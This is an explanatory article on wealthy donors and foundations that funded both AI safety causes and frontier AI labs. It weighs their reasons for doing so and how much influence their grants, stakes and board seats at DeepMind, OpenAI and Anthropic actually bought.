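# AI safety donors who also put money into frontier AI labs

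## Who funded both AI safety and the companies building AI, and why?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm, through technical research on how AI systems behave and through policy work. A small number of wealthy people and foundations have paid for much of it. Several of these donors have also put money into frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They have funded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

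Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is the clearest case. In December 2026 he told the BBC that humanity could face extinction in the coming years if AI slips beyond human control. According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he called for a moratorium on training further models, though people could keep using existing ones. Yet Tallinn is also one of the earliest and largest investors in Anthropic, which trains such models. In 2021 he led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) gives the reported value of his holding as about $18 billion.

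### How Tallinn came to fund both

Tallinn's concern about AI goes back to March 2009, when he spent four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Tallinn had been a sceptic until that conversation, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). The meeting took place before DeepMind was founded in 2010, although *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) traced Tallinn's concern to his experience as an early investor in that company.

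Tallinn then donated and invested at the same time. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and he gave money to MIRI and to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He also invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. One of them was DeepMind, and he sat on its board. Through MIRI he met researchers who later led the field, including Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic.

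Press accounts conflict on whether Tallinn also gave money to OpenAI. Kahn called him an early backer. Semafor wrote three years later that he had met regularly with Amodei and others there and offered to support OpenAI's safety research, but put no money in. Both reporters had spoken to Tallinn, so neither account is clearly more reliable. OpenAI wrote in early 2018 that it was broadening its base of funders, so a gift around that time is plausible but unconfirmed. Any money from Tallinn would have been a donation and not bought him a stake, because OpenAI was then a pure non-profit with no shares to sell.

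Amodei left OpenAI during the pandemic to start a company. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that he and his colleagues left partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. According to Semafor, Tallinn heard of the plan and contacted Amodei at once. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian retelling of a Forbes article, instead reports that Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 as one of several possible investors. Tallinn had mixed feelings about the company from the start. He told Semafor that "it's great to have this safety-focused thing" but that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up.

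By April 2023, Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause new research for six months, and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn still rated Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading firms, but he doubted that anyone should be doing what it did. His position has hardened since. In the December 2026 interview, he said of AI training, "That process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

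### Grants, stakes and votes

A grant is a gift, so the giver owns nothing afterwards and gets no money back, though it may attach conditions or decline to renew the grant. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes an ordinary safety grant, in which Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as The Next Web noted.

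An investment buys a stake, which is a share of ownership in a company. The stake can rise or fall in value, the owner can sell it if there is a buyer, and it may carry votes. Tallinn has both invested in and donated to Faculty, a London firm that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. He was an early investor, and his investment company held just under 9% of Faculty's shares in 2020. Kahn reported that Tallinn also gave Faculty cryptocurrency, worth about $750,000 at the time, to pay for research on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable. Tallinn's shares gain value if Faculty prospers, but he earns nothing from the gift, however well the research goes.

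Young companies sell stakes in funding rounds, in which a group of investors buys newly issued shares on agreed terms. The first large round is usually called Series A and the next one Series B. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law review article on AI start-ups, cites a rule of thumb that a round's lead investor supplies 30% to 80% of the money, sets the financial terms and often takes a board seat. If Anthropic's Series A followed that pattern, Tallinn, who led it, paid between $37 million and $99 million. The actual figure is undisclosed, and the round departed from the pattern in at least one way, since Tallinn took no board seat.

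Venture capitalists, who invest professionally in start-ups, normally ask for preferred shares. Holders of these shares can often elect one or more directors and veto certain major decisions, and they may be paid before ordinary shareholders when the company distributes money. A director votes on the company's decisions, including whom to hire or fire as chief executive. A board observer attends the same meetings but has no vote. SCAI's biography *Jaan Tallinn* describes Tallinn as a former "investor director" of DeepMind, meaning a director who joined the board as an investor rather than as a manager.

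Each new funding round shrinks the percentage that earlier investors own, which is called dilution. It can reduce an investor's say in a company while making the investor much richer. Suppose a donor pays $10 million for a tenth of a company, which later sells new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged total for $200 million. The donor's shares now make up 8% of the company (10% × 0.8). At the new price the company is worth $1 billion, so the donor's stake has grown from $10 million to $80 million. After six rounds of that size, the donor would own about 2.6%. Frontier labs raise money often because they need enormous sums for computing power, so an early backer without special contractual rights should expect to lose voting weight quickly.

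A company can issue some shares with extra votes and others with none, so an investor's share of the votes can differ from its share of the company. After Anthropic listed on the stock exchange in November 2026, its seven founders held a minority of the shares but 50.1% of the shareholder votes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Amazon and Google together owned more than twice as much of the company as the founders did. A large stake is therefore weak evidence of control, and assessing each donor's control requires knowing what rights came with the money.

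Grants can carry such rights too. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. This gave Open Philanthropy a board vote, which most of Anthropic's shareholders lack, though it received no shares.

### The donors and their payments

The table lists the best-known people and organisations that have supported both AI safety and a frontier lab. "Terms undisclosed" means that any special rights are not public, which is common for private companies.

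| Donor | Lab | Year | Grant or stake | Amount | Rights obtained | Safety giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind; Anthropic; OpenAI (disputed) | Before 2014; 2021 and 2022; unclear | Stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic; any OpenAI money was a gift | Undisclosed; led Anthropic's $124 million Series A | Board seat at DeepMind; no board seat at Anthropic | Co-founded two institutes on existential risk; gave to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |
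| Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic | 2021 | Stake | Undisclosed | Terms undisclosed | With Cari Tuna, more than $5 billion to all causes through Good Ventures, including AI safety |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 2017 | Grant | $30 million over three years | Board seat for Holden Karnofsky, 2017 to 2021 | One of the field's main grantmakers; $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017 alone |
| FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried | Anthropic | 2022 | Stake | $500 million | Shares without votes | Backed several efforts to reduce AI risk before FTX collapsed |
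| Elon Musk | DeepMind; OpenAI | Before 2014; from 2015 | Stake; gift | Undisclosed; tens of millions of dollars | Terms undisclosed; board seat at OpenAI until 2018 | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015; gave to the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Peter Thiel | DeepMind; OpenAI | Before 2014; 2015 | Stake, through the firm Founders Fund; pledged gift | Undisclosed at the time | Terms undisclosed | Early donor to MIRI under its former name, the Singularity Institute |
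| Eric Schmidt | Anthropic | 2021 | Stake | Undisclosed | Terms undisclosed | Funds AI safety research through the foundation Schmidt Sciences |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Anthropic | 2021 and 2022 | Stake | Undisclosed | Terms undisclosed | $15 million commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation |

Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy have separate rows, although the money comes largely from one fortune. The OpenAI payment was a charitable grant that professional staff had recommended, and it bought a board seat. The Anthropic payment was an investment. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts the couple's total giving at more than $5 billion, but that covers many causes besides AI, so it is a poor measure of how much either of them has spent on safety.

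Many of the investors in Anthropic's first two rounds also funded AI safety. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor in its Series A. Other participants included Moskovitz, Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures), a foundation concerned with risks from new technology. A year later, Anthropic announced that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had led its Series B. His associates Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center. FTX provided $500 million of the $580 million raised, or about 86%. Fortune (2025) reported that Bankman-Fried had also funded work on the danger that powerful AI might wipe out humanity.

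Some of the people in the table would probably have invested in AI companies even if they had no concerns about safety. Thiel is a venture capitalist, and Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invests widely in technology. Musk helped to found OpenAI and later started his own lab, xAI, so he is as much a builder of AI as a donor. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed explanations of why someone worried about AI should fund the companies developing it, and most of the reasons below come from them.

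### The reasons the donors gave

Each of these reasons assumes something about what would have happened without the donor's money. A donor can't justify the funding just by pointing to a lab's good safety team, because the lab might have built the same team with someone else's money.

Tallinn's best-known reason for investing in AI labs is that his money can take the place of money from investors indifferent to safety. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor. A funding round has limited room. If the founders can fill it anyway, each dollar from Tallinn keeps out a dollar from such an investor, and the lab ends up no richer than it would have been. This argument depends on the testable claim that the lab would have raised nearly the same sum at nearly the same time without him.

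If r is the fraction of the donor's payment that other investors would have supplied, a payment of x adds (1 − r)x to the lab's funds. With r at 0.9, a $50 million investment adds only $5 million. With r at 0.2, it adds $40 million, and the donor has mostly paid for more AI development. Tallinn thinks r was close to 1 for Anthropic. He has written that the founders could have raised an equivalent sum elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, but that in his view they did not want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in their early strategy.

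Even a high r would not be enough to make the donor's investment beneficial. An investor who loses a place in one round still has the money and may invest it in a less careful rival. Displacement helps only if that money does less harm wherever it goes next than it would have done in the original company. The donor must also use the place well. Keeping out an indifferent investor makes the donor's investment roughly harmless, and any benefit has to come from how the donor votes, what the donor says to the founders or where the profits go.

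Open Philanthropy justified its OpenAI grant mainly by the influence it expected to gain inside the company. Open Philanthropy (2017) stated that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit roughly once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Tallinn hoped to have similar influence at Anthropic, but through someone else. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy, because he was looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about".

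Influence justifies a payment only if the money gave the donor a vote or a hearing it would otherwise have lacked, the donor used it on a decision that affects risk, and the lab decided differently as a result. The change also has to last, because a safety policy that the lab drops once the donor's representative leaves the board is worth much less than one that survives. Open Philanthropy set itself a version of this test in 2017, when it listed as a question for follow-up whether its partnership with OpenAI had led to concrete differences in what the lab did. Such differences are hard to observe from outside, because boards meet in private and a director's best work may be talking colleagues out of something.

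The second part of the same follow-up question, on whether the partnership had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, suggests a separate reason for funding a lab, which is to gain information and relationships. Open Philanthropy expected close contact with a leading lab to improve its understanding of AI research, help it form ties with top researchers and show it which ways of reducing risk were most likely to work. It also wrote that planning ten or more years ahead is very hard, and that working closely with OpenAI would leave it better placed to respond to events. A donor can gain all this without changing anything at the lab. Even finding out early that a lab will not listen would help a donor decide where to make its next large grants.

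The case for the OpenAI grant depends on Open Philanthropy having learned things it could not have learned for less money, and having acted on them. Open Philanthropy already had good access to OpenAI before the grant, since two of the lab's researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers, so the value of the grant lies in whatever the board seat added. The grant was also large for the field at the time, eight times the size of the MIRI grant of the same year. Open Philanthropy justified the expense by arguing that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that work only on reducing risk.

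Another argument is that somebody will build powerful AI, so it should be the most careful lab. Tallinn said, "Anthropic is way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen." He pointed to its method of training models to follow a written set of principles, which Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, and to its decision to hold back its chatbot Claude while it dealt with safety concerns. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly about OpenAI in 2017, when it judged the lab's leaders to be highly aligned with its own values.

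This argument holds only if the lab is more careful than its rivals in ways that affect the outcome, and stays so once it has customers and shareholders to satisfy. Its caution must also affect more than its own products. For instance, rivals might copy its methods, governments might write its practices into law, or the lab might be the first to reach a dangerous capability and choose to wait. These gains must outweigh the harm from adding a competitor, which is the "proliferation" that worried Tallinn in 2021.

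This argument is in some tension with displacement. If other investors would have supplied the money anyway, the donor did little to bring the careful lab into being, but if the lab needed the donor, the investment added to the total spent on AI. A defender can use both arguments for one investment only by specifying what was replaceable. Perhaps other investors could have supplied the cash but not the patience, so that a lab with sympathetic early owners could be more cautious than the same lab with impatient ones. That position is coherent, but it depends on how the early owners actually influenced the company's choices.

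The last reason is profit. Tallinn has summed up his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and has said that his giving rises and falls with his wealth. He adds that his philanthropy is needed most if AI progresses fast, which is also when shares in AI companies should do best. Economists and philanthropists call this mission hedging, which means owning assets that gain value when the donor's cause most needs money. An investor can make this argument without having voting rights, so it could apply to FTX's shares in Anthropic, but not to Open Philanthropy's payment to OpenAI, because a grant earns no return.

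The relevant profit is smaller than the total gain, since the same money would have earned something elsewhere. Suppose a donor's $10 million stake grows to $1 billion, while an ordinary portfolio would have turned it into $30 million, and the donor gives half of the difference to safety. The investment has then produced $485 million in additional safety grants. This justifies the investment only if the grants do more good than the investment did harm, which requires that the donor really gives the money away and that there are good projects to fund.

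The money also has to arrive in time, and a stake in a private company is hard to sell. Anthropic's shares have traded on a public exchange only since November 2026. Tallinn has written that illiquidity is a big constraint on his philanthropy and that his policy does not work well if dangerous AI is very close.

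## What did early investors in DeepMind gain for safety?

DeepMind is the earliest test of whether an investor worried about AI safety can make an AI company safer. Its early backers bought their shares between 2011 and 2013 and sold them when Google acquired the company in January 2014.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could match people at all intellectual tasks. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis stalling on stage before he named that ambition at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. The Singularity Institute (later MIRI) ran the summit with Peter Thiel's support. DeepMind's first large investor, Thiel, therefore came from the same small circle that was warning about AGI.

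### Who invested, and when

DeepMind raised £2 million in February 2011, £15 million between December 2011 and February 2012, and £25 million in 2013, according to *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), which reconstructs the company's ownership at the sale. In 2010 few venture capitalists were willing to back a start-up with such large ambitions and no business plan, but Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, was. Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, until the founders changed his mind. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* adds that Luke Nosek represented the firm on DeepMind's board.

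Tallinn has said that his fund took no part in DeepMind's first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Profiles often list him beside Thiel as one of the people who got DeepMind started, but the official dates fit his account. Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the company's entry in the UK register, gives 23 December 2011 as the day he became a director, ten months after the first round and five days before DeepMind issued the first shares of the second.

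The correction matters for the displacement argument because the first £2 million, which Tallinn did not supply, was probably the hardest money to replace. By the end of 2011 DeepMind had a famous backer, so another investor would more likely have bought Tallinn's shares if he had not. If so, his money did little to speed the company up, but it also had little effect on who owned it.

Musk invested later. Benzinga's *Elon Musk called AI an existential risk for human civilization* retells a New York Times report of a 2012 conversation in which Hassabis told Musk that his plan to colonise Mars would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk was speechless, and invested soon afterwards. Based on that date, he bought his stake either at the very end of the second round or in the third.

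The table gives the main known holdings when DeepMind was sold. Reported prices range from $500 million to £400 million (about $660 million at the time). The values below assume a price of $600 million and that every share received the same amount.

| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at the sale | On the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million | Yes, through Nosek |
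| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million | Yes |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million | Yes |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million | Yes |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million | No |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | Not published | About 1% | About $6 million | Yes |

Founders Fund held a larger stake than any single founder, but the three founders together held more, at 30.7%. Hassabis began with about 80% and had lost most of that percentage to dilution.

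### What Tallinn and Musk wanted

Tallinn was already worried about AI when he invested. He had come across one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 and spent most of a year reading the rest. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he then wrote to Yudkowsky that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was among humanity's top tasks. He hoped that investing in DeepMind and other AI companies would give him influence over safety and displace less careful investors.

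Musk described a more modest purpose. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had not bought shares in DeepMind to make a return (transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*). "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence," he said, because he thought the outcome might be dangerous. *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (AI Business, 2017) reports that he gave Vanity Fair much the same reason three years later. Both statements date from after the sale, so they are weak evidence of what he thought when he invested. But they fit his position as a 3% shareholder without a board seat, who could watch the company more easily than direct it.

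### What a director with 1% could do

Tallinn's directorship gave him more influence over safety than his shares did. As a director, he could vote, see the company's confidential papers and question its managers. He could press the founders to hire safety researchers or to keep a dangerous result secret, and they would have had to hear him out.

Tallinn's legal duties as a director limited how he could use his vote. Directors must act in the way they think most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, even if they represent a particular investor. They must also consider the company's effects on the wider community. Tallinn could therefore argue that recklessness would be bad for DeepMind, but he could not vote simply as a delegate of the AI safety movement.

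Tallinn was also only one of six directors by the end. A DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders "always held a board majority", but this does not match the number of directors on the register. Hassabis was the only founder among three directors for most of 2011, and from June 2013 the three founders shared the board with Nosek, Tallinn and Bart Swanson, an executive. The spokesperson may still have been right if the founders' votes counted for more. If each director had one vote, Tallinn, Nosek and Swanson could together have denied the founders a majority, but Tallinn could not have blocked the founders alone if they agreed with each other.

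A director has even less power over a sale. A buyer acquires a company by buying its shares, so the shareholders make the final decision. Private companies that take venture capital usually have a drag-along clause, which lets holders of an agreed majority force everyone else to sell on the same terms. Founders Fund and the three founders together owned 58% of DeepMind. With a simple-majority clause, those four could have sold the company over everyone else's objections. A 75% threshold would have required more sellers, but not necessarily Tallinn. Even without a drag-along clause, British law lets a bidder that has won 90% of the shares in a takeover force the remaining shareholders to sell.

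Founders Fund had more leverage. A British company needs 75% of the votes cast to change its constitution, so an investor with more than a quarter of the votes can block a change. If the fund's shares carried ordinary votes, its 27% stake was enough to do this. But the fund managed other people's money and stood to receive about $164 million from the sale, so holding out for better safety terms would have been costly.

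All six directors, including the founders, left the board on 24 January 2014. Tallinn had been a director for 25 months. The new directors included an attorney whose listed address was Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

### The terms the founders negotiated

DeepMind sold because it needed more capital, data and computing power than its backers had supplied. In 2015, under Google's ownership, it spent £44.3 million on payroll and related costs and lost £54.3 million, more than the £42 million it had raised in its three rounds. Keeping the company independent would have required an owner ready to cover losses of that size every year, and a donor with Tallinn's wealth in 2014 could not have done so.

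Musk tried to buy DeepMind, but the attempt failed without Thiel's support, according to *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. This is the clearest case of an early investor trying to change who would control DeepMind. The purchase would have been a gain for safety only if Musk had been a more careful owner than Google.

The founders bargained for safety terms instead. 9to5Google, summarising Hodson's article, describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that Google and DeepMind signed in the year before the acquisition. It barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and promised an ethics board that would have sole control of any AGI DeepMind created. Hassabis said separately that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

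On paper, these terms went far beyond anything a 1% shareholder could have demanded. The founders had their own reasons to want them. Legg had said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. The founders also had bargaining power, because Facebook was interested in DeepMind too and Google was paying largely for researchers who could leave. Tallinn may have encouraged the founders to hold out, and because boards meet in private, outsiders can't rule out that he improved the deal. But according to accounts of the negotiation, Hassabis and his colleagues secured the terms, and they would probably have asked for much the same without him.

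### What became of the ethics board

Google and DeepMind never published the names of the board's members. One of Hodson's sources said all three founders sat on it. The only meeting described in public accounts took place in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and the guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn.

Musk and Hoffman later backed OpenAI, which launched that December as a counterweight to Google. In a passage quoted in the review, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited the two men in good faith, and they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross him". Hassabis believed that a meeting meant to bring powerful people together over safety had helped create a competitor.

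Musk gave a different explanation under oath in April 2026, during his unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that OpenAI came about essentially because of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk was an interested witness, and Hassabis had been hurt by the outcome, so neither account settles what part the meeting played. Both accounts suggest that Musk did not trust the ethics board to restrain Google, as does an email from the trial. In it, Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as an effective counterweight to Google DeepMind and would try to create one through Tesla (Robertson, 2026).

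If Musk invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, the investment worked, because he learned enough about the company to fear it. He responded by funding another lab. Whether that made AI safer depends on whether competition from that lab restrained Google or sped it up.

### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get stronger protection than the ethics board offered. They asked Google for a separate legal structure and considered one used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks the month before. DeepMind remained wholly owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

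The UK company register contains one possible trace of the plan. Companies House's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED* records a company formed in August 2019. It was limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that many British charities use. It went into voluntary liquidation in June 2023 and was dissolved in March 2025, according to Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*. The form and timing would suit a company set up to give DeepMind independence, but no public filing connects it to the talks.

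Google has since drawn the lab closer. It merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, in 2023. In February 2025 it removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which made the promise about military use look weaker still. Hassabis gave up daily control of the lab in August 2026. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works in Mountain View, reports directly to Google's chief executive and does not have the chief executive title himself. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google said Hassabis was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy.

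### Influence after a sale

When Google took over DeepMind, Tallinn lost his vote and his access to board papers. He could also no longer claim to be keeping out a less careful owner, since Google had replaced all the investors. He kept a profit of about $6 million, which was large by the standards of AI safety at the time. By 2018 he had given more than $600,000 to MIRI, more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute and nearly $200,000 to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His DeepMind proceeds would have covered all three several times over, but he also had his Skype fortune, and no public record shows which money paid for which gift.

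The founders' agreement could in principle outlast the sale, but it was hard to enforce. It was between Google and DeepMind, which Google owned once the sale closed, and a company is unlikely to sue its owner for breaking a promise. DeepMind's investors did nothing visible to fix this. After the sale they had no votes, and no public document gave them a right to enforce the terms. In practice, the founders could hold Google to the agreement only by threatening to leave, and that threat weakens as a lab grows and its founders step back. A safety-minded investor who expects a sale would need to ensure, before it closes, that a body outside the buyer's control has the legal right to enforce the buyer's promises.

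## What did donors' money buy at OpenAI?

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a charity funded by donations, so its early backers held no shares, unlike DeepMind's, who sold theirs to Google. In its defence against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI (2025) told a federal court that it received about $133.2 million in gifts between 2016 and 2020. Musk gave about $38 million and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, so two donors worried about AI risk supplied roughly half of the total. Each also had a seat on the board for a time.

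### The published case for the $30 million

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with the proposal that became the March 2017 grant of $10 million a year for three years, with Karnofsky joining the board. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work, most of which was research to make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this when it announced the grant, but it was paying mainly for the partnership.

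Open Philanthropy's most important aim for the partnership was to increase work on reducing AI risk, both inside OpenAI and elsewhere. It thought a leading lab that took the risk seriously would make the subject more respectable and create good jobs for researchers who might otherwise avoid it. It also hoped to gain knowledge and contacts, and to be better placed to promote its own priorities within AI.

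OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had disagreed about how to reduce the risk. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might be right, but might also be backwards if labs needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected new ones. It counted the different starting points as a reason to work together, which made sense only if OpenAI's leaders kept listening once they had the money.

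Open Philanthropy was also comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget because OpenAI had other large sources of money. That reasoning is sensible for a grantmaker that doesn't want a charity to depend on it, but the other funding also limits the grantmaker's leverage because the charity can continue without its grant.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would decide whether to renew the grant. It would then consider whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. It also planned to check whether OpenAI was still among the few leading research groups and how far the two organisations' views still matched. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the three-year review. Good Ventures, the foundation that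 supplied the money, keeps a public record of the grant, which repeats the original terms and reasoning but does not assess the results.

### Karnofsky's years on the board

The public knows very little about what Karnofsky did as a director. A defender of the grant who later discussed it with him wrote that he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. But no public document credits him with a particular decision, and OpenAI has not published how its directors voted.

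His voting weight is easier to establish. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings and old web pages. The table uses those lists and assumes each director had one vote.

| Date | Directors | Director with ties to Open Philanthropy | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | Holden Karnofsky | 17% |
| February 2018, after Musk left | 4 | Holden Karnofsky | 25% |
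| End of 2020 | 8 | Holden Karnofsky | 12.5% |
| End of 2021 | 9 | Helen Toner | 11% |
| November 2023, before the vote on Altman | 6 | Helen Toner | 17% |

The biggest known change during Karnofsky's term came in March 2019, when OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. The founders had concluded by 2017 that building AGI would cost more than donors would give. The new company could offer investors and employees a limited share of its profits, and the charity's board still controlled the structure it belonged to. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, states that OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the company, that the limit on profits was above $250 billion, and that the charity would share in what remained only after investors had reached that limit.

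Karnofsky's position on this is private. The change made his board seat more valuable, because the charity's directors now controlled a business that might become enormous. It also made the seat weaker, because the business depended on money from investors rather than donors.

Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion, 33 times the Open Philanthropy grant. In return it got rights to up to $20 billion of the profits and became the only cloud computing supplier for both the charity and the company. It also got an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model, which OpenAI could not make open source during that year. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. It secured its rights in multi-year contracts, whereas Open Philanthropy had relied mainly on one director's ability to persuade the others.

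### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than a year after the three-year grant ended. He resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI did not announce his resignation. Helen Toner had joined the board that September. She worked at a Georgetown University think tank on technology and security and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

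Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose Toner to replace him, because OpenAI added her to its website at about the time it removed him. The inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as an expert on AI policy and listed Open Philanthropy only as a former employer. A reader of Loeber's timeline objected that the agreement on the seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but could not have insisted on her. Karnofsky has also described the deal as a seat for a few years.

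If the reader is right, Open Philanthropy had no board seat of its own after 2020, only a former employee on the board, Helen Toner, whom it could not instruct, remove or replace. This was proper, since Toner's duty was to OpenAI's mission, but it left Open Philanthropy with no recourse if she lost her seat. A permanent right to appoint a director would have been much more valuable. Open Philanthropy never said publicly whether it had asked for one.

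### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board in the first seven months of 2023. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements, according to the same reader, so the board shrank from nine to six. On 17 November four of the six dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the board's chairman. The four were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

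On a board of nine, the four directors who voted for the dismissal would have needed a fifth vote. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. The donor's former employee could therefore take part in the dismissal mainly because other directors had left.

Toner testified in 2026 that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) report on the trial, she attributed the decision to a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty and candour, rather than to any one act. She also said she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Open Philanthropy had hoped that a close partnership would help it understand AI and react to events, but by late 2022 a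 seat on OpenAI's board did not guarantee advance notice of the company's most important product.

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, describes how OpenAI gave its board unusually wide discretion, so that directors could put other interests ahead of profit. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that after they did, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed itself. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. According to questions put to Altman in court and reported by California Insider, his conditions had included removing the old board and giving Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, a say in approving the new one.

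The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees work for his successor. Most of a lab's value lies in its researchers and computing power. OpenAI's researchers were free to resign, and Microsoft, which supplied the computing power, was ready to hire them. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since their share of OpenAI's profits would be worth little if the company fell apart. If they had left, the charity would have controlled an almost empty company, while they continued building the same technology at Microsoft, where Toner had no vote.

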